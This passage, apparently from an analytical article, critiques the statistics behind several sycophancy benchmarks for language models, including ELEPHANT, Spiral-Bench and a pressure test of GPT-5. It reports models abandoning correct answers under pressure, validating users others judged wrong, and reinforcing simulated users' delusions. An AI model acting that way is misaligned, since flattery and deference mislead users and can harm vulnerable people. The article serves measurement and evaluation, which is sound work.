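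GPT-5's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 92.5% under pressure, the smallest gap behind any claim in the paper by Çelebi and colleagues. They describe the rise as consistent with training that makes answers more resistant to pressure. GPT-5 corrected 14 wrong answers and abandoned 10 right ones, so the claim rests on a net difference of four questions (McNemar's test, p = 0.4).

Two of the paper's summaries also don't match its counts. The paper reports 82% "robust correctness" for GPT-4o mini, but the model was right both times on only 756 questions, or 58%. The 82% covers everything outside the follow rate, including wrong answers that differ from the expert's. GPT-4o mini scores higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on this measure (82% to 77%) but answered a smaller share of questions correctly both times (58% to 63%).

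The other problem is the statement that models adopt 98% of false claims about global facts on average. This can't be the average of all 22 models, because GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o adopted the false claim on only 9%, 15% and 22% of those questions. The 98% figure matches the result for GPT-4 alone. Even with correct averages, comparisons between subjects are hard to interpret because each subject has its own expert and wording. If models defer more in law than in anatomy, the reason could be the subject or the wording of the attorney's claim.

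### Precise scores and a tie for first

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 11 models respond to people seeking advice or making doubtful assumptions. The prompts were 3,027 open-ended questions, 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, 3,777 statements that assume something unproven, and 1,591 conflicts told from both sides. The models gave one reply per prompt, and GPT-4o labelled whether each reply validated the user, was indirect, or accepted the user's framing. For the conflicts, the models also gave a one-word verdict, and telling both sides that they weren't at fault counted as moral sycophancy.

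Cheng and colleagues' comparison is the most carefully reported of those discussed here. They state that every 95% margin of error is below 4 points. They also had three people label 450 replies to check the judge model, and repeated the scoring with other judge models.

Readers could still misuse the 4-point limit on the margins of error by dismissing smaller gaps between models. On the first two datasets, a model's score is its own rate minus the rate for human replies, so each margin includes uncertainty about the human rate. That rate is the same for every model, so it cancels when we compare two of them. On open-ended questions, for example, GPT-5 scores 32 points on indirectness and Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 35. Their error bars may overlap if the margins are near 4 points, but the gap has a standard error of only about 1.3 points (p = 0.02), even without pairing the two models' replies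 by question.

The paper's results table shows the least sycophantic model in each row in bold. On the statements with doubtful assumptions, Gemini scores 28 and DeepSeek-V3 scores 29. The standard error of that gap is about 0.9 points, and rounding alone could change the gap by almost a point, so the two models are effectively tied.

The judge is a larger source of uncertainty than the sampling. It agreed with the human majority on at least 83% of replies for each behavior, but 150 labelled replies per behavior across 11 models leaves at most about 14 per model, far too few to show that the judge's errors are equal for two models. This matters for a gap of 3 points, but much less for the 44 points by which Gemini is below the next model on validating people whom others judged to be in the wrong.

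The paper slightly overstates Gemini's results by calling it "consistently the least sycophantic". Gemini has the lowest score, or ties for it, on 7 of the 11 measures, but it comes sixth on validation in open-ended advice.

### Do the measures rank models alike?

We used ELEPHANT's published scores to check whether the 11 models rank in the same order on its three behaviors. The table shows the rank correlation between each pair of behaviors, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

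| Behaviors compared | Open-ended advice | Writers judged wrong | Both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation and indirectness | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Validation and framing | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Indirectness and framing | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

All nine correlations are positive, but most are modest. Each is also very uncertain because it is based on only 11 models. The interval for the correlation of 0.03, for example, runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. Noise in the scores can't explain the disagreement, because the standard errors are around one point and the models often differ by tens of points. GPT-5 was the least indirect model with people judged to be in the wrong, scoring 32 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its rate of accepting their framing was 15 points higher than Claude's.

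Models can also rank differently on the same behavior when the prompts change. Their rankings for indirectness correlate between 0.75 and 0.92 across the three datasets, so indirectness seems to be a fairly stable property of the models. Their rankings for validation correlate at only 0.21 between open-ended advice and the posts by people judged to be in the wrong. Qwen 2.5 validates users least of all the models on the advice prompts and second most on the posts.

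Syco-bench's four tests measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend, mirrors the user's position, favors ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusional statements. Its results page reports substantial differences between models on each test but generally weak relationships between the tests. Çelebi and colleagues put the correlations below 0.3. The page suggests the relationships are weak because either the tests capture separate aspects of sycophancy or some of them don't measure it well.

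Noise is a third possibility. Random error lowers the correlation we observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If each test had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. To rule this out, we would need to run each test again on new items and measure how well its two sets of scores correlate.

Gemini's opposite positions on ELEPHANT and SycEval may partly reflect the models tested, since ELEPHANT used Gemini 1.5 Flash and SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro. SycEval's rates were also close together, from 56.71% for ChatGPT to 62.47% for Gemini, and about three quarters of what it counted as sycophancy led to a correct answer. All this makes the two results weaker evidence of a reversal. The correlations within ELEPHANT are a better test because they use the same models throughout.

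A single sycophancy score has to weight each measure, and the ranking can depend on the weights. The plain average of all 11 ELEPHANT measures, where lower is less sycophantic, is 0.23 for Gemini, 0.38 for GPT-5, 0.41 for Claude and 0.42 for DeepSeek. Without the one-word moral verdicts, GPT-5 and DeepSeek tie at 0.40 and Claude moves to last at 0.44. Gemini leads either way, but second place depends on whether we think a model should be penalized for telling both sides of a conflict that they did nothing wrong. More data wouldn't settle that, so I would publish the measures separately.

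### Thirty conversations with one kind of user

Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench tests how models respond to a user who drifts into delusion. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the language model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 scores the replies. Models earn points for pushing back or suggesting professional help and lose them for flattery or encouraging delusions. In the results The Decoder describes, GPT-5 came first with a safety score of 87 out of 100, OpenAI's o3 also scored above 86, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 came last with 22.4.

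The turns in a conversation depend on each other, so each model has 30 independent observations, not 600. A 1-point gap would be significant only if the differences between two models' scores on matching conversations had a standard deviation below 2.7 points. That seems unlikely, because the simulated user responds to what each model says, so two conversations with the same opening can soon have little in common. GPT-5 also judges its own replies, which is another reason to be skeptical of a lead of one point or less.

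The 65-point gap between first and last place is too large to be explained by sampling noise. If the final score is an average over conversations, the gap is more than 6 standard errors from zero even in the noisiest possible case, where each conversation scores either 0 or 100.

Spiral-Bench's 30 conversations with a seeker can't support a general claim about how models treat vulnerable users, because they cover only one type of user. *AI induced psychosis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested models with a different set of simulated users, and Claude 4 Sonnet did quite well despite doing poorly on Spiral-Bench. The post concludes that Claude is susceptible to the particular persona in Spiral-Bench. The two tests also used different scoring, so the persona may not be the whole explanation.

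*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used a similar set-up to compare ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through the public chat interface and through the API, the version developers access. Two people graded all 1,120 of the chatbots' turns alongside a GPT-5 judge, which is much more human checking than most benchmarks get. The charts show labelled 95% intervals. However, each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, according to the paper's project page. If scores within a conversation had a correlation of 0.3, the 280 turns in each combination would give about as much information as 42 independent turns, so intervals that treated every turn as independent would be far too narrow.

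The audit also found that the same API endpoint reversed its behavior between two tests two months apart. An interval from the first test would not have covered that change, however many conversations the test included. Reports of sycophancy scores therefore need to include the test date and exact model version.

A developer that publishes scores for its own models chooses the test and also has an interest in the result. An outside tester has less reason to pick items or prompts that favor the model. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with their in-house evaluations, and Anthropic's tests included sycophancy, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). But the companies switched off some safeguards outside the models, so the results apply to the models themselves and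 may not match what users of the finished products see.
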